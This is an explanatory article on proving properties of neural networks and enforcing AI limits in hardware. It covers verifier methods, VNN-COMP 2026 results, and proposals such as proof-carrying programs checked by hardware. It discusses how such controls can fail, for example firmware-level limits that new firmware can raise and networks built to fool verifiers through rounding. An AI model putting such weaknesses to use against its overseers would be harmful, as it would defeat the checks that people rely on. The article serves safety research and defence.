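# Formal verification and hardware-enforced limits as guarantees for advanced AI

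## What does it mean to guarantee that an AI system is stable or safe?

Formal verification, a branch of computer science, uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every allowed input. The proof applies to a formal model of the system. A hardware-enforced limit is a bound that circuits or physical devices impose on a computer and that its software cannot change. Some AI researchers want to combine the two, so that advanced AI would run only on machines that require a proof that it stays within stated bounds. Whether this could work depends a good deal on what people mean by "guarantee", "stable" and "safe", each of which has several meanings in this field.

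### Testing and proof

The usual argument for preferring proof to testing predates modern AI. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could know that a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers works correctly. There are $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, and each took his university's machine some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform, so its users need all of them to be correct. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal faults but can never show that there are none. People who treat the mechanism as a black box can only test samples, so to establish that it is correct they have to reason from its internal structure.

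For a neural network, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the problem in one line. Let $f$ be the function that the network computes, $X$ the set of admissible inputs and $\psi$ the property wanted of the output. The task is to decide whether

$$\forall x \in X,\ \psi(f(x)),$$

that is, whether the property holds for every $x$ in $X$. A test picks one $x$ and looks. A proof settles the whole of $X$, even where $X$ has infinitely many members. In practice a verifier (the program that attempts the proof) usually hunts for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it can show that none exists, the property holds; if it finds one, the engineers have a concrete failure to study.

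A proof doesn't cover inputs outside $X$. It also covers only a description of the machine, while a test runs on the machine itself, including any faults it has. Tests can therefore catch some errors that proofs cannot, so people who rely on proofs still test.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes each sum through a simple rule. One common rule, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit example data. The result is a short routine of multiplications and additions, which any programmer can follow, plus a long list of numbers with no explanation of what any of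 them is for.

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) illustrate the difficulty with two small networks, each with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and a patient reader can work out that the network computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and Bollig notes that what it computes is less clear. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93).

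Those three tests suggest that this network also returns the larger number, give or take a little. It does not. For (−3, −2) the larger number is −2, and the network's output is 0.07. In fact the output never falls below 0.07, whatever the inputs. The last layer computes

$$0.24\,h_1 + 0.84\,h_2 + 0.97\,h_3 + 0.07,$$

where $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the outputs of the middle units. ReLU keeps all three from being negative, and their multipliers are positive, so the sum cannot be less than 0.07. This is formal verification in miniature. The argument covers infinitely many inputs, and it came from the structure of the network, as Dijkstra advised.

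It also came from a network with nine weights. Real networks can have millions, and the largest language models have far more. Every weight can still be inspected, but reading them no longer reveals what the network will do. Dijkstra wanted programmers to structure their programs so that correctness is easy to demonstrate, but networks are not trained to have such a structure.

### The vocabulary of a proof

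A *specification* is a precise statement of the property to be proved, such as "the output is at least 0.07 for every pair of inputs." "The network is safe" doesn't qualify until someone defines "safe" in terms of inputs and outputs, which can be harder than the proof. Bollig points out that nobody knows how to write down which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Other properties are easier to state. For example, a bank might require that a network's loan decisions stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes.

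The *formal model* is the mathematical description of the system, and where relevant its surroundings, that the proof is about. The proof above treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round. With 64-bit floating-point numbers and rounding downwards, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ comes out as 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the machine's precision or order of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable because each one analysed the exact network rather than the one that would run.

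A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a false property is proved. Checking three inputs and concluding that "this network returns the larger number to within 0.25" is unsound, as the input (−3, −2) shows. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) similarly points out that a test suite used as a verifier will sometimes accept incorrect programs.

A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question of its kind. Trying all $2^{54}$ multiplications is both sound and complete, but it is useless in practice because it would take 10,000 years. Most practical tools give up some completeness. For example, a checker might look only at the signs of the last layer's weights, report the lower bound found above when they are all positive, and return "unknown" otherwise. This checker is sound because it never reports a false bound. It is incomplete because it returns "unknown" for some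 networks that do respect the bound, since a larger positive weight elsewhere can cancel a negative one. An "unknown" from a sound but incomplete verifier is therefore no evidence that a system is unsafe.

A *certificate* is a mathematical object that is easier to check than to find and whose validity implies the property. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 shows that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding these factors takes some searching, but anyone can check them in seconds without trusting whoever supplied them. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro base much of their case for provable AI on this asymmetry. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they report that a checker for MetaMath, a system of machine-readable mathematics, has only about 300 lines of code. In their scheme, even an untrustworthy AI could write proofs, as long as it did not write the checker.

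Finally, the *trusted computing base* is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold: software, hardware and assumptions. The best-known example of keeping it small is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core that controls everything else on the machine) with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts seL4 at around ten thousand lines and the Linux kernel at around 20 million. But the proof still depends on assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, that about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. Reviewers have to check those parts by other means, but this is still a great improvement on having to trust the whole kernel, because they know exactly which parts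 to check.

### Four things called stability

In control theory, the engineering of systems that steer themselves, a system is stable if it returns to a resting state after a disturbance, as a drone does when it levels out after a gust. This depends on a repeating loop in which the controller acts, the drone moves, sensors measure its motion, and the controller acts again. A proof of stability therefore needs a model of the drone's physics as well as of the controller. The proof usually relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases at every step as the system approaches its resting state.

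Machine-learning researchers more often mean that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. The precise version is local robustness, which requires every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a correctly classified input $x_0$ to receive the same class as $x_0$. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call this the most widely studied property in neural network verification. It concerns a single pass through the network, with no feedback loop or physical system, and each proof covers the neighbourhood of one input.

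Robustness and stability are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. A controller that ignores its sensors and always outputs zero is perfectly robust, because no change to its input can alter its output. But if it is used to balance a pole upright on a cart, the pole falls over at the first nudge.

A third meaning is that behaviour stays the same after further training. Developers often retrain a network on new data, and a property proved for the old weights may not hold for the new ones. One of Bollig's example specifications can express this requirement by defining two networks as equivalent on a set of inputs if they choose the same class for every input in the set. Bollig intends this for replacing a large network with a smaller one, but it applies equally well to a network before and after retraining. However, such a proof covers only two particular networks, and the next round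 of training produces another. A guarantee given in advance would have to cover every set of weights the training procedure could produce. Equivalence is also not always desirable, since developers usually retrain a network to change its behaviour.

Writers on advanced AI also worry about whether a system's goals would survive if it rewrote itself. A proof that they would survive would have to cover every successor the system might build, including successors of successors. It would also need a definition of "goal" precise enough to check against a list of weights, and it is far from obvious what that definition would be. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a related safeguard called "meta-contracts", formal rules that restrict how anyone may create or alter the other rules that a machine enforces, for example by requiring a vote. These would protect the rules around a system from being rewritten,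 but they would not guarantee that the system's goals stay the same.

The phrase "provably stable" is incomplete unless it specifies what kind of stability was proved. A drone maker with a Lyapunov function and a vision researcher with a robustness proof can both use it accurately, but neither has proved anything about what happens when the system is retrained or modifies itself.

### Where a limit sits

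A computer has layers, and the lower ones generally control the upper ones. Applications, the programs that people use, are at the top, and an AI model runs in this layer. The operating system is below them, and its kernel runs in a privileged mode of the processor. Heiser explains that applications can reach the hardware only as the operating system permits. An attacker who takes over privileged code can therefore do anything with the machine.

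Firmware is lower still. It is the software stored on a chip or device that controls it directly. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, explains that firmware stays in place when the power goes off. Some devices keep the same firmware for life, while others accept updates. The notice announces guidelines for preventing, detecting and recovering from unauthorised changes. The circuits are below the firmware, and the power supply is below everything else.

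The same limit can sit at any of these levels. Suppose an operator wants to cap how hard an AI chip may work. The application could slow itself down, the operating system could limit the program's time on the chip, or the firmware could hold a maximum power setting. A circuit could also have a built-in maximum that no instruction can change, or a breaker on the supply line could trip when the current gets too high. A limit is hardware-enforced if no software, including firmware, can change it, so only the circuit and the breaker qualify. The firmware setting is inside the chip and looks like hardware, but anyone who can install new firmware can raise it.

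This distinction matters for proposals to regulate AI through its chips. NVIDIA's H100, a processor for AI work, already has counters that track how many operations it performs, and some policy researchers have suggested using them to enforce legal limits. But the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest of three metering designs against a determined adversary. A separate processor in a sealed enclosure, monitoring everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, would be easier to protect from physical tampering, but nobody has a working version yet.

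Someone with physical access and the right tools may still be able to defeat a limit that no software can change. Circuits also act only on physical quantities. They can count operations, block a connection or cut the current, but they cannot distinguish a medical question from a request for help with a weapon. A rule about the content of an AI's answers has to be enforced at a higher level of the system or translated into something a circuit can measure.

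### The strong and the weak claim

The strong form of the claim is that nobody should deploy a powerful AI system without a proof that it meets its safety specification and hardware that enforces the result. Tegmark and Omohundro defend roughly this position. In their proposal, every program would carry a machine-checkable proof of compliance, and the hardware would run only programs that have one. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They also argue that because a computer has only finitely many states, a safety property with no proof must be violable in some way, which a sufficiently capable adversary may well find.

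The argument is good within the formal model, but applying the model to the world introduces uncertainty. The seL4 Foundation concedes that its own proofs give no absolute guarantees about the real world. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that they do not expect the programs carrying these proofs to be neural networks, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. AI would help discover the algorithms, and people or machines would then re-create them as ordinary code with proofs attached. The strong claim is therefore partly a proposal to replace the kind of AI that exists now.

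The weak form is that engineers should use proofs and hardware limits wherever they work, alongside testing, monitoring and other methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is close to this position. It describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, and suggests proving properties of AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain it. But it judges that present methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. The research programme of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) falls between the two forms. It asks for a quantitative guarantee relative to a model of the world, but would accept a bound on probability instead of certainty.

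One useful proof about one component is enough to support the weak claim, but the strong claim requires a specification, a model and a proof for every system powerful enough to matter, before anyone switches it on.

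## How is a property of a neural network proved?

To prove that a network $f$ has a property $\psi$ on a set $X$ of allowed inputs, a verifier has to rule out every counterexample, that is, every $x$ in $X$ for which $\psi(f(x))$ is false. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

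Each input can be any number from −1 to 1, so $X$ is a square. Suppose an engineer needs a guarantee that $y$ never exceeds 2.5. A counterexample is a point in the square where $y$ is greater than 2.5. This network is small enough to work through by hand, and the leading verifiers apply the same steps to far bigger networks.

Many properties can be stated as a bound on a single number. For local robustness, that number is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for another class. If the difference is above zero for every other class and every input within the chosen distance, no change of that size can alter the answer.

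### Why the problem is hard

A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0, z)$. When its input $z$ is positive, the unit is on and passes $z$ along unchanged. When $z$ is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function on a region with flat sides. Finding the largest value of such a function is called linear programming, and computers do it quickly. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, so 300 units can have about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

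Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this weakness extends beyond one method, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into it. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

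The checking half is simple: run the network on the proposed counterexample and look at the output. For the other half, Katz and colleagues translated a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the solver must choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU unit can then evaluate a clause with entries $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

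$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\bigr).$$

This gives 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds these results across all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only when every clause holds. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the total can reach that number could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

The construction also has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1, which represent neither true nor false. One way is to require $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ to be zero, since on this range it is zero only at 0 and 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with just one layer.

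NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. The Reluplex program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It lets the input and output of a ReLU unit be temporarily inconsistent and corrects them as it goes, considering the on and off cases separately only if the same unit has needed five corrections. Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 ReLU units. They found that considering both cases for about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the states of the rest. Even so, proving one property for 41 of the networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

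Verifiers have improved a lot since then. VNN-COMP is an annual competition that tests them on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled every question about the collision-avoidance networks, with a time limit of less than two minutes per question.

### Three bounds on one small network

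The fastest way to bound $y$ in the two-unit example is interval arithmetic, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2. ReLU sets negative values to 0, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 2, and their sum lies between 0 and 4. The bound $y \le 4$ is correct but too weak for the engineer, who needs a bound of 2.5. A verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

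The bound is loose because the separate ranges for $h_1$ and $h_2$ omit the fact that both cannot reach 2 at once: $h_1$ does so only when $x_2 = 1$, and $h_2$ only when $x_2 = -1$. The error compounds in deeper networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the better bounds inside their test networks with interval bounds, the final bounds moved by less than 6 in a four-layer network but by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

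Linear relaxation keeps the link between the two units. It encloses the bent graph of ReLU between two straight lines, one above and one below. If a unit's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

In the example $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the line is $0.5z + 1$. Using it for both units gives

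$$y \le 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 1 + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. CROWN, a method that several leading verifiers build on, makes these substitutions backwards from the output to the input, so the final bound is a linear function of the original inputs. Calculations of this kind, including the interval version, are called bound propagation.

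The slope of the lower line can vary, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge \alpha z$ holds for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If $\alpha = 1$ for both units, the lower bound is $y \ge 2x_1$, whose minimum is −2. The minimum rises to −1 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and to 0, the true minimum of $y$, with $\alpha = 0$. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good values of $\alpha$ by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps as in training. Every $\alpha$ in this range gives a valid bound, so a poor search wastes time but cannot make the result false.

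In this example the search cannot improve the upper bound, because the upper line has no adjustable slope, but it can help in larger networks. If a later layer multiplies a unit's output by a negative weight, the upper bound on the final result depends on that unit's lower line, whose slope the search can adjust. Better bounds on early layers also narrow the ranges $l$ and $u$ in later layers.

To get below 3 here, the verifier has to split. If $h_1$ is off, then $y = h_2$, which is at most 2, and that case is finished. If $h_1$ is on, then $y = x_1 + x_2 + h_2$, and relaxing $h_2$ still gives only 3, so the verifier splits again:

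- With both units on, $y = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1 \le 2$.
- With $h_1$ on and $h_2$ off, $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$.

These cases cover the whole square, so $y$ never exceeds 2, and the engineer has the guarantee. No better bound is possible, because the input (1, 0) gives exactly 2. This method is called branch and bound. There were four combinations of states, but the verifier checked only three cases because the bound in the "off" case was already good enough. In a large network, one good bound can make it unnecessary to check millions of combinations.

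A verifier can also split the input set instead of fixing the states of units. Dividing the square into four equal strips by the value of $x_2$, and relaxing each strip separately, gives upper bounds of 2.3 and 2.4, which would also satisfy the engineer. Splitting the input set works well for controllers with a few inputs, but an image has thousands, and halving the range of each one even once would produce more pieces than any computer could process.

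### How α,β-CROWN combines them

α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, uses all of these ideas. It computes relaxed bounds, tunes the $\alpha$ values, and branches where the bounds are still too loose. The β in its name refers to how it uses the condition that each split adds.

Suppose one branch assumes $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and the current upper bound on some quantity is $1 - (x_1 + x_2)$. Over the whole square, this can be as large as 3. Inside the branch, $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ cannot be negative for any $\beta \ge 0$, so adding it to an upper bound leaves a valid upper bound. With $\beta = 1$, the variable terms cancel and the bound falls to 1. The verifier tunes $\beta$ along with $\alpha$. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this avoids solving a separate linear program for every branch. The remaining computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor can do for thousands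 of branches at once.

The computation a proof needs depends mainly on the number of undecided units, whose inputs could be positive or negative. If the bounds show that a unit's input always has the same sign, the verifier can treat the unit as linear without splitting it. Each undecided unit can double the number of branches, so $k$ of them can require $2^k$ branches. Enlarging the set of allowed inputs tends to leave more units undecided, which is one reason a proof about tiny changes to one image is easier than a proof about all images.

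The way a network is written also affects how hard its properties are to prove. One set of problems in the 2026 competition came from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove. A verifier can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured α,β-CROWN in branch-and-bound mode, the separate $\alpha$ values stored for each unit were a bigger obstacle than the network's weights.

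### When the verifier is wrong

All of these methods are sound on paper, but the programs that carry them out can have bugs. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues list these totals for the main part of the 2026 competition, which had 3,373 problems:

| Verifier | Incorrect results, or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
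| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools are not on the list. The figures include cases where a tool said that a property fails but did not supply a valid counterexample, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, which made the tool look much less sound than it may be.

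The list can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, ACT reported proofs for all 200, and α,β-CROWN came next with 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may all be correct, but the designers of these problems had already removed the images on which an ordinary search for counterexamples succeeded, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose an unsound verifier.

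Two other sets of problems test the verifiers more directly. SAT ReLU contains 100 logic puzzles with known answers, turned into networks in much the same way as in the NP-completeness proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, made all 14 of its errors on these puzzles. SoundnessBench includes false properties whose counterexamples are hard for the usual search methods to find. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, and their verifier's only error was on one of its problems.

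Vibecheck, which came second, has no errors on the list, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. This is encouraging, but it differs from Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, in which an untrusted AI may write proofs but not the program that checks them. With Vibecheck, people have to trust the results of a program that an AI helped write.

Rounding is a separate source of error. Szász and colleagues exploited the difference between a network computed with exact real numbers and the same network run on a computer. Rounding can also affect the verifier's own calculations. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point numbers in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and, if the error grew too large, rebuilt the calculation from the original equations. They acknowledged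 that these measures increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

Rounding also causes disputes over counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the problem's constraints. For example, the property $y \le 2$ is true of the two-unit network on the square. The input (1.00001, 0) gives $y = 2.00002$, but it lies just outside the square. If the judges accept this input as a counterexample, one tool can receive credit for proving the property and another for refuting it.

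The organisers changed the rule for 2026 so that the submitted input must meet the input constraints exactly, and the judges run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full and shows that any tool claiming a proof was wrong. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still earns its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the judges' run is also subject to rounding and a borderline case could come out differently on another machine.

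Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and at present accepting one usually means trusting the verifier. To address this, the verifier can output a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For the two-unit network, the certificate would list the three cases and the inequality that settles each one. The simpler program would confirm that the cases cover the whole square and that the inequalities are correct, using exact fractions if necessary.

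Katz and colleagues listed checkable proofs as future work in 2017, and the competition's organisers now aim to require them in the longer term. These proofs may be very large, since Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for the property that took 110 hours. Checking them would protect users from bugs in the search, and from rounding errors in the verifier if the checker uses exact arithmetic. A proof about exact real numbers would still not cover rounding in the network when it runs.

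### Certificates that hold with a stated probability

When a network is too large for these methods, engineers can use a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose an engineer draws 999 random inputs from the square, with every point equally likely, and sorts the outputs from smallest to largest. The 990th will be about 1.96. The next input drawn the same way has at least a 99% chance of giving an output no larger than this value, where the probability is taken over both the original sample and the new input. The calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for networks of any size. The developers of NNV, one of the competition's verifiers, added a conformal method for this reason, while noting that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

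The true maximum of $y$ is 2, however, so some outputs exceed the conformal bound. The bound allows this for a small share of inputs, which includes every input with $x_1 = 1$. An attacker can choose such an input every time. The 99% guarantee also holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the sample, so it does not cover a controller tested in summer and used in winter.

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of certificate, for classifiers. It replaces the original classifier with a new one that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and one class has probability at least $p > 0.5$ of being the answer on a noisy copy. Then the new classifier gives that same class for every input within a distance

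$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The reason is that a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the class cannot lose its majority.

The theorem has an ordinary mathematical proof and covers every input within the distance, including one chosen by an attacker. But nobody knows $p$ exactly, so it has to be estimated by sampling. If the network returns a class chosen beforehand on all of 1,000 noisy copies, then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified distance is about 1.23. That leaves a 0.1% risk that the sample was misleading and the certificate is wrong. More samples can reduce that risk, but each one requires another run of the network. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to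 the original network used without the noise.

Some sampling methods give no probability with their results. SobolBox, another competition entry, tests well-spread points, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. On one set of 21 problems, it found 10 counterexamples while the two best tools found 12, and the organisers marked two of its answers wrong.

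The usefulness of a stated probability depends on how often the system acts and who chooses its inputs. A controller that makes ten decisions a second and fails on 1% of them will fail about once every ten seconds.

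## Which properties of neural networks can be proved today?

The VNN-COMP competition gives a broad public picture of what verifiers can do. In the main part of the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues tested 13 tools on 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182.

The 94% figure applies only to these problems, and engineers may not be able to settle the same share of their own questions about neural networks. Many of the problems came from researchers who build verifiers, and a set of problems counted in the main part only if at least half the participants voted for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 sets. One set, about classifying sentences, supplied almost a third of all the problems. The results for particular networks and properties are therefore more informative than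 the total.

### The 2026 competition

Every tool ran on a rented Amazon server. Teams chose among three server types of equal cost, and ten of the 13 tools used the type with a single graphics processor and 24 GB of graphics memory. The time limit per problem was 20 seconds for sentence problems, 100 seconds for several sets of image problems, and an average of 20 minutes for the largest network. With an hour per problem, the same tools might settle some that they left unsettled. Teams could also adjust their tools to each set of problems, which an engineer with a new network might not know how to do. The organisers want to reduce this tuning in future.

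SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation, but it never splits a problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties against the winner's 1,982. Counterexamples are often easy to find when they exist. Most of the difficulty is in proving that there are none, and splitting helps greatly with that.

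Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems settled, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Both also work on nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh with 1,378 problems settled. This gap somewhat overstates Vibecheck's advantage, because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and entered only 13 sets. Even so, after two months of work, Vibecheck overtook tools that research groups had developed over several years. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. All three competed again in 2026, and Vibecheck beat NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

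Vibecheck mostly combines published techniques, although its developers think its method for splitting cases on a graphics processor may be new. Vibecheck and the winner left many of the same kinds of problem unsettled. On one set of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems and Vibecheck settled 158. These results suggest that AI can greatly reduce the work of writing a verifier, but that the remaining problems are hard for the underlying methods, not just for one program.

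### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets, using the sizes that Ladner and colleagues list. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, mainly the weights. Where the proved and refuted problems don't add up to the total, the rest are unsettled.

| Property | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
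| Sentence classifiers give the same class throughout a box of inputs | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Collision-avoidance networks obey up to ten rules | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Estimates of an aircraft part's remaining life are robust, monotonic or within a set range | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small vision transformers are locally robust | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
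| Traffic-sign classifiers are locally robust | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object are locally robust | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Generated road scenes show a car at about the requested distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| VGG16, an image classifier, keeps its answer when pixels change | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

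VGG16 is the largest network, with about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer. α,β-CROWN still proved all 18 of its properties, but left 77 of the 200 transformer problems unsettled. This is possible because a property can concern a very small part of what a network does. The VGG16 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, so the input size in the table is an upper limit on how many inputs vary.

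Changing a single pixel often leaves the verifier with few cases to split. Each unit in VGG16's first layer takes input from a three-by-three patch of pixels, and the layer applies 64 different filters at every position. Changing one pixel away from the edge can therefore affect only $9 \times 64 = 576$ of the layer's more than 3.2 million units. The change spreads through later layers, but it is often too weak to switch a unit on or off, so few units are undecided. The same can be true when every pixel changes, provided that each changes very little.

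Large networks with few inputs can also be manageable to verify. The networks that generate road scenes have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, one for the distance to the car and four for the surroundings, so a verifier can split the input set into smaller parts. Another set of problems includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zero because the designers rearranged separate calculations into one large network. α,β-CROWN settled all 32 problems in that set.

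How easily a property can be proved also depends on the type of calculation the network performs. In the traffic-sign networks, most weights are either 1 or −1, and units jump between two values instead of changing gradually as ReLU units do. Two straight lines can bound such a jump only loosely. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. The most accurate of these networks recognises 96% of the German traffic signs in its test set, so high accuracy on ordinary pictures does not imply robustness to small changes.

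Transformers are difficult for a different reason. A step called attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose a number $a$ lies between −1 and 1. Then $a \times a$ is never negative, but a verifier that treats the two factors as unrelated can conclude only that the product lies between −1 and 1. To make the vision transformers verifiable, their designers gave them only two or three layers and simplified another part of the standard design. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The designers also removed the images for which a simple verifier could already find a proof, so the unsettled share is larger than it would be on a random sample. The set of 100-class classifiers leaves out easy images in the same way.

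Most of these results treat networks as exact mathematical functions. PyRAT's developers say that it also accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) goes further by stating properties of the program code itself, including its rounding. The paper provides 912 test problems in C for general software verifiers. Its largest complete networks have 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as VGG16. Even the problems that researchers set themselves are therefore much smaller when they include the details of the running program.

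### What a provable network gives up

A network can be hard to verify because it is not robust, or because it is robust but the calculated bounds on its outputs are too loose to prove it. Certified training tries to improve both the robustness and the bounds. During training, it calculates bounds on the network's outputs for slightly altered images and adjusts the weights partly to tighten those bounds. The resulting network is somewhat less accurate on unaltered images than one trained normally.

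Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University measured the trade-off between accuracy and provable robustness for one of the 2026 problem sets. He trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. He then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove that each answer stays the same when colour values change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people would hardly notice. One network classified 83.54% of the original images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images both classified correctly and proved robust, was 66.04%. Ordinary networks can exceed 95% accuracy on these images, so the guarantee comes with lower accuracy even before excluding the images without a proof.

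Allowing a bigger change lowers both ordinary and certified accuracy. When each colour value could move by 8, a network of the same design reached 57.19% ordinary accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 41.21% and 27.81%, even though each colour value could move by only 1.

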